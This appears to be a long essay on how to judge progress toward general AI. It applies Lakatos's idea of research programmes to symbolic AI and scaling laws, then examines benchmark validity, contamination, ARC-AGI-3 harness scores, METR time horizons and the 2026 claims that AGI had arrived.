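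Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend raised the main objection. A degenerating programme can always recover, and Lakatos set no time limit, so researchers can't use his standard to decide when to give up. AI provides an example. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus trace two opposed visions of computing back to the early 1950s. Few researchers worked on neural networks in the 1970s, and someone who applied Lakatos's standard then might have told them to stop.

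The core assumption of symbolic AI was that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols by explicit rules. In 1992 Hubert Dreyfus called symbolic AI a degenerating programme in Lakatos's sense, and the history supports him fairly strongly. Researchers began with general methods, such as those in the General Problem Solver. When these failed on realistic problems, they added specialist knowledge. The resulting expert systems made absurd mistakes on unusual inputs, so researchers decided that programs also needed common sense. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense facts by hand for decades. He hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading, but it never became the general learner he had in mind. After each failure, a defender could say that the program needed more knowledge.

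This case understates the progress made in the 1970s. The idea that programs failed for lack of specialist knowledge implied a new prediction, that programs with enough of it would perform like specialists. The expert system XCON did, and so did DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements and which even Lighthill praised. Symbolic AI was therefore progressive for a while, and began to degenerate when researchers started explaining every failure as a need for more knowledge.

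David Chapman, a former AI researcher, writes in his 2018 Meaningness essay *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* that symbolic AI collapsed around 1990 and that its greatest defect was that nearly all of it was false. This is a reasonable verdict on its theories of how people think, but many of its techniques still work. For example, the kernel of the proof assistant Lean checks proofs by applying explicit rules to symbols.

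### The turn to narrow problems

In the 1990s many researchers gave up on general intelligence and worked on narrow problems with measurable results, such as recognizing speech or reading handwritten digits. Typically, an organizer gave every group the same training examples, kept the test examples secret, and scored all the programs with the same formula. For speech, the formula was

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*)/*N*,

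where *S* is the number of words the program got wrong, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words actually spoken. A program that transcribes a 200-word speech with six wrong words, two missing and two extra has an error rate of 5%.

Shared tests made claims of progress much easier to verify. Rivals could repeat a test, and naming part of a program UNDERSTAND did not raise its score. Small improvements also added up, because everyone could see which methods had worked and copy them. Funders liked shared tests too. DARPA, the American defense research agency, had begun organizing contests based on them in the 1980s, after years of paying for AI projects that were hard to compare.

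Measuring progress on separate tasks left generality unmeasured. A program that halves the error rate in speech recognition may be no better at anything else. In 1995 Nils Nilsson, a veteran of the field, urged his colleagues to keep their "eye on the prize" of general intelligence. The researchers who later adopted the name AGI similarly thought that a thousand narrow programs would not add up to a general one. They held their first full conference in Memphis in 2008. With the return to this goal, progress was again hard to check, because each group had its own design and there was no common measure like the word error rate.

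Speech recognition, one of the narrow problems, eventually brought researchers back to the general goal. Speech recognizers have to choose between phrases that sound alike, such as "recognize speech" and "wreck a nice beach", so researchers built models that estimated which word was likely to come next. They scored a model by the probability it gave to the words people actually used. Large language models are trained on the same task, and researchers still score them in essentially the same way.

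### Scaling laws as predictions

That score is called the loss, and lower is better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability *p*, its loss on that word is −ln *p*. A probability of 1/10 gives a loss of about 2.3, and a probability of 1/5 gives about 1.6. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that the average loss fell along a smooth curve. If the developers divide their computing well between the size of the model and the amount of text, the loss is proportional to

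*C*^(−0.05),

where *C* is the amount of computing used in training. Ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 11%. Halving it takes 2²⁰ times as much, or about a million.

Scaling laws gave the neural network programme numerical predictions about machines that nobody had built yet. Symbolic AI never had such predictions. The core assumption of the scaling programme is that larger networks, trained with more data and computing, will keep becoming more capable across many kinds of task.

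The programme's first major correction was progressive in Lakatos's sense. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any extra computing power to train a bigger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted new curves and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. This implied that existing models were much too big for the amount of text they were trained on. The team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Training each model took about the same amount of computing power.

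In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power as GPT-4. Outsiders can't repeat the prediction because OpenAI kept the training data and the model's design secret.

Scaling laws predict how well a language model will guess the next word on average, but not whether it will be able to prove a theorem or plan a budget. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) notes that predictions in deep learning usually hold only in closely related settings, whereas the same law of gravity applies to objects on Earth and to the Moon's orbit. Researchers also do not agree on why the exponent in scaling laws is about 0.05 rather than 0.1 or 0.01. In this respect they are a little like the Babylonian astronomers, who could predict eclipses without a physical explanation for them.

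### What would mark scaling as degenerating

Since 2024 companies have also scaled the amount of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and the time a model spends reasoning before it answers. A skeptic could call this a repair, made because further gains from text alone had become too expensive. Lakatos's standard is whether the change predicted anything new. In September 2024 OpenAI published curves showing that its model o1 got better at competition mathematics as either quantity increased, which suggested that more of both would bring harder problems within reach. Two years later OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem. On the evidence of 2026, the scaling programme is clearly progressive in mathematics and software. The case is weaker for work that calls for judgment, where models are still much less reliable.

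Suppose Larkfield, the fictional company from earlier sections, announces that its next model will use ten times as much computing, have an 11% lower loss, and complete 40% of a fixed set of consulting projects instead of 20%. The loss falls by only 3%, the model completes 22%, and the company blames poor data. This does not yet show that its programme is degenerating. If Larkfield predicts that cleaner data will put the next model back on the curve, and it does, the company has learned something about data. But if it blames the data this year, the chips next year and the choice of projects the year after, without any of these explanations leading to a successful prediction, its programme is degenerating.

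The scaling programme could show other signs of degenerating even if the loss kept falling as predicted. People might stop finding anything that new models did better. Developers might have to collect thousands of examples for every new kind of task, much as the builders of expert systems had to write new rules for every subject. Or a rival approach might correctly predict where the scaled models would fail, and then succeed there with less computing. But if companies couldn't afford the next tenfold increase in scale, the programme would stop without degenerating, because nobody would have tested its prediction.

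### Standards of rigor

Two recent papers propose more general criteria for good work in AI. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of rigor. Conceptual rigor means using clear terms. Epistemic rigor means establishing knowledge that others can reproduce, explain and use to make predictions. Operational rigor means making systems that perform reliably in practice. Nguyen thinks modern deep learning researchers have put operational rigor first, which helps explain how the field can advance so fast while they remain unsure why their systems work.

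Conceptual rigor can settle some disputes without an experiment. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says today's language models are intelligent and understand language as people do. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, has said AI systems are not even as smart as a house cat. According to Nguyen, people who disagree like this are often judging different things, such as behavior versus reasoning.

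Nguyen also distinguishes reproducing a *result*, which means rebuilding the method and getting similar numbers, from reproducing an *inference*, which means changing the setup and still reaching the same conclusion. A claim that one design is better than another may pass the first test and fail the second, because which design performs better often depends on the data or settings.

*Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers usually take rigor to mean only the correct use of mathematical and computational methods. The paper proposes six kinds of rigor. The questions in this table paraphrase the paper's, and most of the examples come from cases in earlier sections.

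| Kind of rigor | Main question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Is the background knowledge sound? | Trying to detect criminals from photographs of faces |
| Normative | Which values and customs shaped the work, and are they stated? | Replacing human volunteers with simulated ones without discussing what is lost |
| Conceptual | Are the ideas under study clear? | Calling a program's main loop UNDERSTAND |
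| Methodological | Are the methods suitable and correctly applied? | Training each model once when luck affects the score more than the claimed improvement |
| Reporting | Are the findings presented clearly and fairly? | Publishing 20 successes and leaving out 980 failures |
| Interpretative | Do the conclusions follow from the findings? | Treating a win at chess as evidence of general intelligence |

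The example of the faces shows why the longer list is useful. A team could use excellent statistics, a huge collection of photographs and a careful test, and still produce nonsense, because there is no good reason to think that faces reveal criminal character. The two papers use "epistemic" differently, Nguyen for reproducible, explanatory science and Olteanu and colleagues for the assumptions researchers start from.

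Normative rigor is the most debatable item, because a researcher's values can affect which question she asks without affecting whether her answer is true. But Olteanu and colleagues' demand is modest. They mostly want researchers to state their values openly so that others can argue with them.

Chapman doubts that any single set of standards is enough. In his Meaningness essay, he argues that AI has always borrowed its criteria from at least six fields. Scientists look for true explanations, engineers for dependable solutions to well-defined problems, and mathematicians for proofs. Philosophers ask what words such as "knowledge" mean, and designers make something useful when the problem is vague. The sixth field is spectacle, which aims to amaze an audience.

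The Navier–Stokes result shows how much these standards can differ. It fully succeeded as mathematics and as a spectacle, but engineers can't tell from it whether the system is dependable, and scientists can't tell why it worked.

Chapman worries most about spectacle, because a good demonstration can mislead the researchers as well as the audience. SHRDLU's conversation about blocks persuaded many people that symbolic AI was on the right track, but by 1986 its creator, Winograd, had concluded that the program only appeared to understand. Chapman compares such demonstrations with an early advertisement for a dishwasher. Viewers who saw only dirty dishes and then clean ones might have imagined a two-armed robot and expected it to do other chores, such as making the bed.

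He proposes more experiments as the remedy. He complains that a typical paper reports a design's accuracy on a task without testing any hypothesis about why it got that result. To find out, researchers would have to vary both the design and the task systematically, which is a lot of work and rarely wins competitions. That complaint still applies to much of the field. His guess that machine learning would lead to a series of useful appliances rather than anything general looks much weaker in 2026, when a single model can translate a letter, repair a program and prove a theorem.

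## What test scores can show about general ability

Nobody can try a model on every task people do, so researchers give it a few hundred questions and infer the rest. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional company from earlier sections, announces that its new model scored 90% on a 500-question test called General Reasoning. To conclude that the model reasons well in general, a reader has to accept four premises:

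1. The questions are a fair sample of what people mean by reasoning.
2. The model did not meet the answers during training.
3. The testing conditions were fair.
4. A model that succeeds on these questions will succeed on other tasks that need reasoning.

Even the 90% score is uncertain, because it depends partly on which questions the designers happened to pick. With 500 questions, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or 2.6 percentage points either way.

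People usually take the fourth premise for granted because humans who are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. An adult who can solve difficult equations can almost certainly count the mugs on a table. A model can solve the equations and still miscount the mugs, so its success on one kind of task is much weaker evidence about its other abilities than a person's success would be.

### Construct validity

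Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test for traits such as personality that they cannot observe directly. A mathematics exam written in French would have poor construct validity in an English school, because a low mark might only mean that the pupil's French was weak.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how designers of AI benchmarks handle this problem. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 down to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then answered the same questions about each paper. About 78% of the papers defined the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only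 53% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Some of the remaining 47% may be good tests that their designers never checked, and two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. But a benchmark's faults can be hard to spot from a score. For example, if a benchmark takes its questions from an exam that forbids calculators, the numbers will be easy to work with, and a high score won't show that a model can handle harder ones.

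Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked whether tests measure the abilities they are labeled as measuring. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities and the tests measure them properly, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but this was not the case. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just be bad at reasoning.

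The similar rankings are weak evidence of a single general ability behind all the tests. Some models are better all round than others, much as older children have both bigger feet and bigger vocabularies, even though foot size and vocabulary are not one ability. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate out this overall difference between models.

### Contamination and selective reporting

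Contamination means that a model's training data included test questions or their answers. Language models learn from much of the public web, which includes many benchmarks, so a high score may partly reflect memorization.

In 2025 Shanchao Liang and colleagues found signs that models remember material from SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real Python software. They gave models the description of a problem, without the code, and asked which file contained the fault. The best model was right 76% of the time. On problems from software projects outside the benchmark, the best result was 53%. A model that cannot see the code has little to reason from, so memory probably explains much of the gap. The models may have memorized the benchmark's answers, or only seen more of the popular projects it draws on. In either case, the benchmark score overstates how well they would do on unfamiliar software.

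A subtler form of the problem arises when a test question resembles one the model has learned. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) classified thousands of wrong answers to easy questions. In about 8% of them, the model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it was given, or accepted a false premise. The classification was approximate because another AI model did it.

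Designers can guard against contamination by keeping questions private. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and held back the other 432. But outsiders can't check the withheld questions for mistakes.

Selective reporting can mislead even when no question has leaked. A model that guesses every answer on a yes-or-no test of 100 questions will average 50%, but if its developers run the test twelve times and announce only the best run, the announced score will be about 58% on average.

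Settings can affect a score much more than luck does. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 under twelve combinations of settings, with scores from 17.5% to 99.9%. The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement gave only the 99.9%, so someone who read no further would not have known how much the score depended on the settings. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize published the full table on the same day, so nobody hid the lower scores, and that OpenAI revised five other published figures after the launch.

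### Chollet's definition and the three ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to go with a new definition of intelligence. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. If two people end up playing an unfamiliar card game equally well, but one learned it in three hands and the other needed three hundred, the first showed more intelligence. By this definition, the chess computer Deep Blue had hardly any intelligence, since its programmers had supplied its skill.

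Some tests of general ability use puzzles that are meant to be new to the solver and require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count.

| Version | What the solver has to do | Some scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Work out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and apply it to a new grid; people take about 30 seconds | About 20% in a 2020 competition; 87.5% for OpenAI's o3 in December 2024 |
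| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with more complicated rules; people take about five minutes | 24% in the 2025 competition |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Play turn-based games without instructions, working out both the rules and the goal | 0.43% for GPT-5.5; 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol; 62.7% or 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra |

*ARC Prize 2025*, by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), reports that the 24% was the best score among 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the third test, even lower than GPT-5.5. The scores then rose from almost 0% to almost 100% within months.

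The third version comes closest to Chollet's definition because it counts the actions a player needs. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished. This baseline is fairly demanding because it leaves out everyone who gave up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, in its more favorable setup and at maximum effort, beat the baseline on 96% of levels and used about 52% fewer actions per level on average.

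However, the count covers only actions taken during the game, while Chollet's definition also takes earlier experience into account. Practice on similar games would let a person or a model finish in fewer actions, and outsiders don't know how many such games a model practiced on in training.

### Astra's two scores

A harness is the software around a model during a test, which sets the model's inputs, memory and available actions. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves as it plays. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

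| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra did well at every level of effort. The information it could keep between moves evidently mattered far more than how long it reasoned about each one. The run with the adapter scored 99.9% and cost about $19,000, while the run without it scored 62.7% and cost about $26,000.

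The argument for using the 62.7% score is that every model is tested under the same conditions, so differences in score come from the models and not from software their companies built. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. The harness supplies all the information a player needs, and deciding what is worth writing down is arguably part of intelligence.

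The argument for accepting the 99.9% score is that the standard harness takes away something the model normally has. OpenAI says that it uses both retained reasoning and condensing in its own products, and that turning them on tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games. The people in ARC Prize's study kept their memories from move to move. If the organizers had erased those memories after every move and left only a notebook, the people's scores would have dropped, and nobody would have taken the lower scores as their true ability. The adapter also contained no hints about the games.

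Burnell and colleagues, whose Google DeepMind framework appeared before Astra, favor testing whole systems, including built-in tools. They argue that a model's parts are becoming hard to separate and that people don't use a bare model. They admit that, by this approach, a person with a calculator would count as more intelligent than the same person without one. ARC Prize's third setup, for example, let Astra write and run code. For one maze game, Astra built programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The human players had neither such tools nor a scratch pad, so that setup measures Astra and its software together.

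Astra's 99.9% is the fairer score for comparing it with people, who also have memory between moves. Its 62.7% is the right score for comparing it with other models that ran in the standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in that harness, so comparing its result with Astra's 99.9% would exaggerate the improvement, though the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score and labels them clearly.

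Neither score shows whether Astra is an AGI. When ARC Prize launched the test, it warned that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Astra's other results also show that a high score on one test doesn't always mean a high score on another. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, but 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on one called AutomationBench.

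### Ceiling and floor

Most benchmarks measure the hardest things a model can do. Kelly and colleagues at Google wanted to measure what a model can do every time. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and tested 18 models on them.

On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. A stricter score counted a group of four questions as passed only if a model answered each question correctly four times, so one mistake in sixteen answers failed the group. On this score, the same five models averaged 86%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4%. All five could answer at least one question in every group, so they rarely lacked an ability altogether.

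GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes must cluster on particular questions. It was right 97.8% of the time on a single try, so if its mistakes fell at random, it would get sixteen answers in a row right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did so 92.4% of the time. Models from several companies often fail the same questions. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused very few failures.

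About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. When Kelly and colleagues raised the effort setting of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its strict score rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematics and symbol problems, but only from 67% to 70% on vision problems.

These results are good evidence against the fourth premise, since the same models can do research-level mathematics. They are weaker evidence that models are less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already got wrong, though most of the 18 models came out later. They also dropped any group of questions if fewer than three of four people could answer its original question. Even so, only 90.8% of individual human answers were right, below the top models' single-try scores. If people did equally well on all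 four versions and their mistakes were independent, they would get a whole group right about 68% of the time (0.908⁴) with one try at each version. Nobody gave people the strict test, so the most important comparison, between people's and models' scores on that test, is missing.

People and models also did poorly on different kinds of question in the exam. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models did badly at counting objects, which people found easy. A designer could make either group score worse than the other by choosing which kinds of question to include.

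### METR's time horizon

METR measures ability in hours of human work instead of percentages. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time, not how long the model takes.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure behind the version that METR used until May 2026. The suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software, each with a program to score the answer. About four engineers typically attempted each task, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. Models then tried the same tasks repeatedly. For each model, METR fitted a curve of the form

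ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit that model's results. When *p* is one half, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

Suppose α is 3.6, β is 0.6, and *t* is in minutes. The horizon is then 2⁶, or 64 minutes. On the same curve, the horizon for 80% success is only about 13 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends the 80% figure for deciding how much work to hand over without review. That is sensible, though an 80% success rate would still be far too low for many jobs.

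METR (2026) found that the best model's horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Horizons later became hard to measure precisely. Cotra's figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could do nearly everything in the suite. METR added Claude Mythos, the last model in that version of the chart, in May 2026. The 80% horizon of about three hours in the section on recent forecasts dates from the same month.

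There are several criticisms of the time horizon:

- **Many human times are guesses.** Nguyen and Fithian report that experts supplied the time for 29% of the tasks, usually because too few people had succeeded. Among the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five.
- **Equal steps are not equally hard.** The fitted curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.
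- **The harness matters here too.** METR runs most models in its own harness, while programmers use commercial tools such as Codex, which may get more out of the same model.
- **The tasks are unusually tidy.** A program can score them automatically, which is not true of choosing a research direction or managing a team.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but doesn't change the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth either.

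METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and some that need judgment. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at one of the judgment tasks, scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has been skeptical of many claims about AI, called the more creative tests a welcome change.

### One number or a profile

A time horizon is easy to understand and comes with years of data, but it mostly covers one profession. Google DeepMind's framework lacks those advantages but covers more abilities, since it would compare a system with a broad sample of adults on each of ten faculties. A model with a 12-hour time horizon could still be very poor at social cognition, and only the scores for each faculty would show it. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a significant weakness in even one faculty will fail at some real tasks that most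 people can do.

The METR and DeepMind methods also use different people for comparison. METR's engineers have professional skills, so matching them is strong evidence of ability in software but no evidence of how a system compares with an average adult. DeepMind's sample would show how a system ranks among people generally, but a system could beat nearly all of them at problem solving and still be worse than an ordinary specialist at a particular job.

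The profile depends on tests that isolate one faculty at a time, and Desai and colleagues' results suggest this will be difficult. If existing tests can't measure reasoning and knowledge separately in AI models, a chart with separate bars for reasoning and memory could show one ability twice. The ten faculties also come from research on people. Burnell and colleagues accept that some of them may not suit machines, and that machines may have abilities with no human counterpart. They recommend using the profile alongside tests of real work, and tasks like METR's could serve that purpose.

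### The charge of moving the goalposts

Supporters of AI often complain that critics name a test a machine must pass to count as intelligent, then announce a harder one when a machine passes. Chess is the usual example. Many people once thought a machine would need something like general intelligence to play at championship level, but hardly anyone thought so after Deep Blue won. ARC Prize has now replaced its own test twice.

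A machine's success on a test can reveal that the test was a poor measure of general intelligence. In 1957, nobody knew for certain whether championship chess required general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that it didn't, because it played brilliantly but could do nothing else. People who then stopped treating chess as a test of general intelligence were learning from that evidence.

Researchers sometimes find faults in a test before a machine passes it. Humanity's Last Exam is a well-known collection of very hard academic questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of its physics questions and found 16 whose official answers were wrong or physically impossible. A physicist who answered all 99 correctly would therefore score at most 84% on them. GPT-6 Astra, with tools, scores 57.2% on the whole exam, so this criticism was not a response to a machine passing it.

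But critics can also abuse this reply, since a determined critic can find some fault in any test after a machine passes it. The reply is more convincing if the critic names a task that the machine still can't do, such as counting mugs reliably, even though the test was supposed to predict that it could. Saying that the test must have been too easy because the machine passed is not an argument.

Critics should also be consistent about low scores. They can reasonably say that a general system must pass ARC-AGI-3 but that passing is not enough. ARC Prize held this position before Astra existed, so it did not change its standard when it declined to call Astra an AGI. But citing GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% score as proof of what the model lacked was a weaker argument than it seemed, because two ordinary settings changed the result so much.

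ARC Prize says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between AI and AGI, so it expects to write new tests for as long as a gap remains. This is reasonable, but it makes the arrival of AGI hard to confirm, because there may still be tasks that people can do and a machine can't, even if nobody has found one. And if designers keep only the questions that machines fail, machines will always fail the test, just as people would do badly on a test made entirely of optical illusions. A fairer method is to choose the tasks before seeing which ones the machine gets wrong.

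Critics can also predict what machines will find hard. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that machines might need many more actions than a person, even in games they solved. Astra then needed fewer actions than a person on most levels, and ARC Prize published the comparison. It reported that its expectation still held for brute-force approaches, but that the leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out how a game works.

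## Claims that general AI has arrived

ARC Prize declined to call GPT-6 Astra an AGI. But within four days of the model's release, the president of the company that built it and the head of the company that supplied its chips both said that AGI had arrived.

### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) also quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

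Brockman hedged his claim, telling the reporters that readers could decide for themselves whether Astra qualified (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it. OpenAI had once expected a moment that everybody would recognize as the arrival of AGI, and he admitted that no such moment had come.

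Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and that Huang was replying to the head of the company that built the data center. These connections are a good reason to want evidence beyond his statement, though they don't make his claim false.

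AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) states that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. That is certainly true of Huang's post. On a podcast in March, he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, found no mention of that definition in September. Brockman's case is less clear, because The Next Web says he was using OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". Even if he was, the phrase does not specify which humans or what they should be compared on.

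A claim that AGI has arrived needs the same parts as a testable forecast, except the deadline. Without those parts, even Astra's supporters cannot explain why it qualifies and its rivals do not. On launch day, Willison (2026) noted that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored Astra at 61 on its intelligence index, level with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Other indexes put Astra slightly ahead. But anyone who calls Astra an AGI should either call Fable 5.1 one too or name the ability that separates them.

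### The specialists who disagreed

Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, would be amazed if Astra had matched *all* human cognitive abilities. He was sure someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Walsh named no examples, but he was probably right, since Astra later made mistakes on the easy questions of Humanity's First Exam. Matching all human abilities is a strict standard, however. If AGI only has to match people at *most* cognitive tasks, a system can qualify and still fail a few that a child finds easy.

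Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued that no definition or measure of AGI is stable enough to judge the claim by, so a high score on a test shows only that the model does well on that test. She concluded that, on the public evidence, Astra had not achieved AGI. Her argument supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can tell, since without a good enough measure nobody can show that Astra isn't an AGI either.

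Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term "AGI", had been using Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, though faster. By itself this is an odd complaint, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel does would easily count as human-level. His better objection was that Astra lacked a creative spark, though he gave no test for one. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, said that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first.

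Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, disagreed with Brockman. He thinks AGI arrived years ago, with the first large language models. He separates generality from skill, and considers those models general, though barely articulate, because predicting the next word of any text requires some knowledge of almost everything. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is superhuman but narrow. His position is coherent and takes the "general" in AGI more seriously than most, but it makes AGI much less important. Investors and governments care about AGI because they expect it to do people's work, and the early language models could do very little of it.

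Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, proposed looking for signs of AGI in real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth should raise real rates by about one point, so if investors expected AGI to bring growth of 10% a year, real rates would be near 10%. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, but he told Roytburg that Astra's release had added little. This check has the advantage that investors lose money when they are wrong. However, it measures what investors expect of the economy, and a machine could match people at most cognitive tasks for some time before companies worked out how to use it.

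Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) makes the weaker argument that the disagreement itself proves AGI has not arrived, since a real arrival would end it. But an arrival would end the disagreement only if everyone meant the same thing by AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree about everything Astra does and still disagree about what to call it.

### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a research conference on the subject, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed since 1950.

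Astra did best on the hardest level of FrontierMath and, in the more favorable of its two setups, on ARC-AGI-3. It did much less well on several tests of practical work, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work (57.9%), and Agents' Last Exam (59.3%). None of these tests has an agreed score above which a system counts as an AGI, so calling any of these results a pass or a fail in that sense would be arbitrary.

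The society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for two of the older tests, the Turing test and the Lovelace Test. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Relying on this evidence assumes, reasonably, that a newer model would do as well as an older one. But if OpenAI had trained Astra always to admit that it was an AI, Astra would fail the Turing test however clever it was. The Lovelace Test may also be too easy for a neural network, since its developers can seldom trace a particular output to a design decision.

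Nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence. Some of the proposed tests are hard to give to a language model. In the coffee test, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine enters a stranger's home and makes a pot of coffee. Astra would need a robot for this, and the robot might be the cause of any failure. A claim of *general* ability covers the untested abilities too, so each gap leaves part of the claim unverified, although an untested ability doesn't count as a failure.

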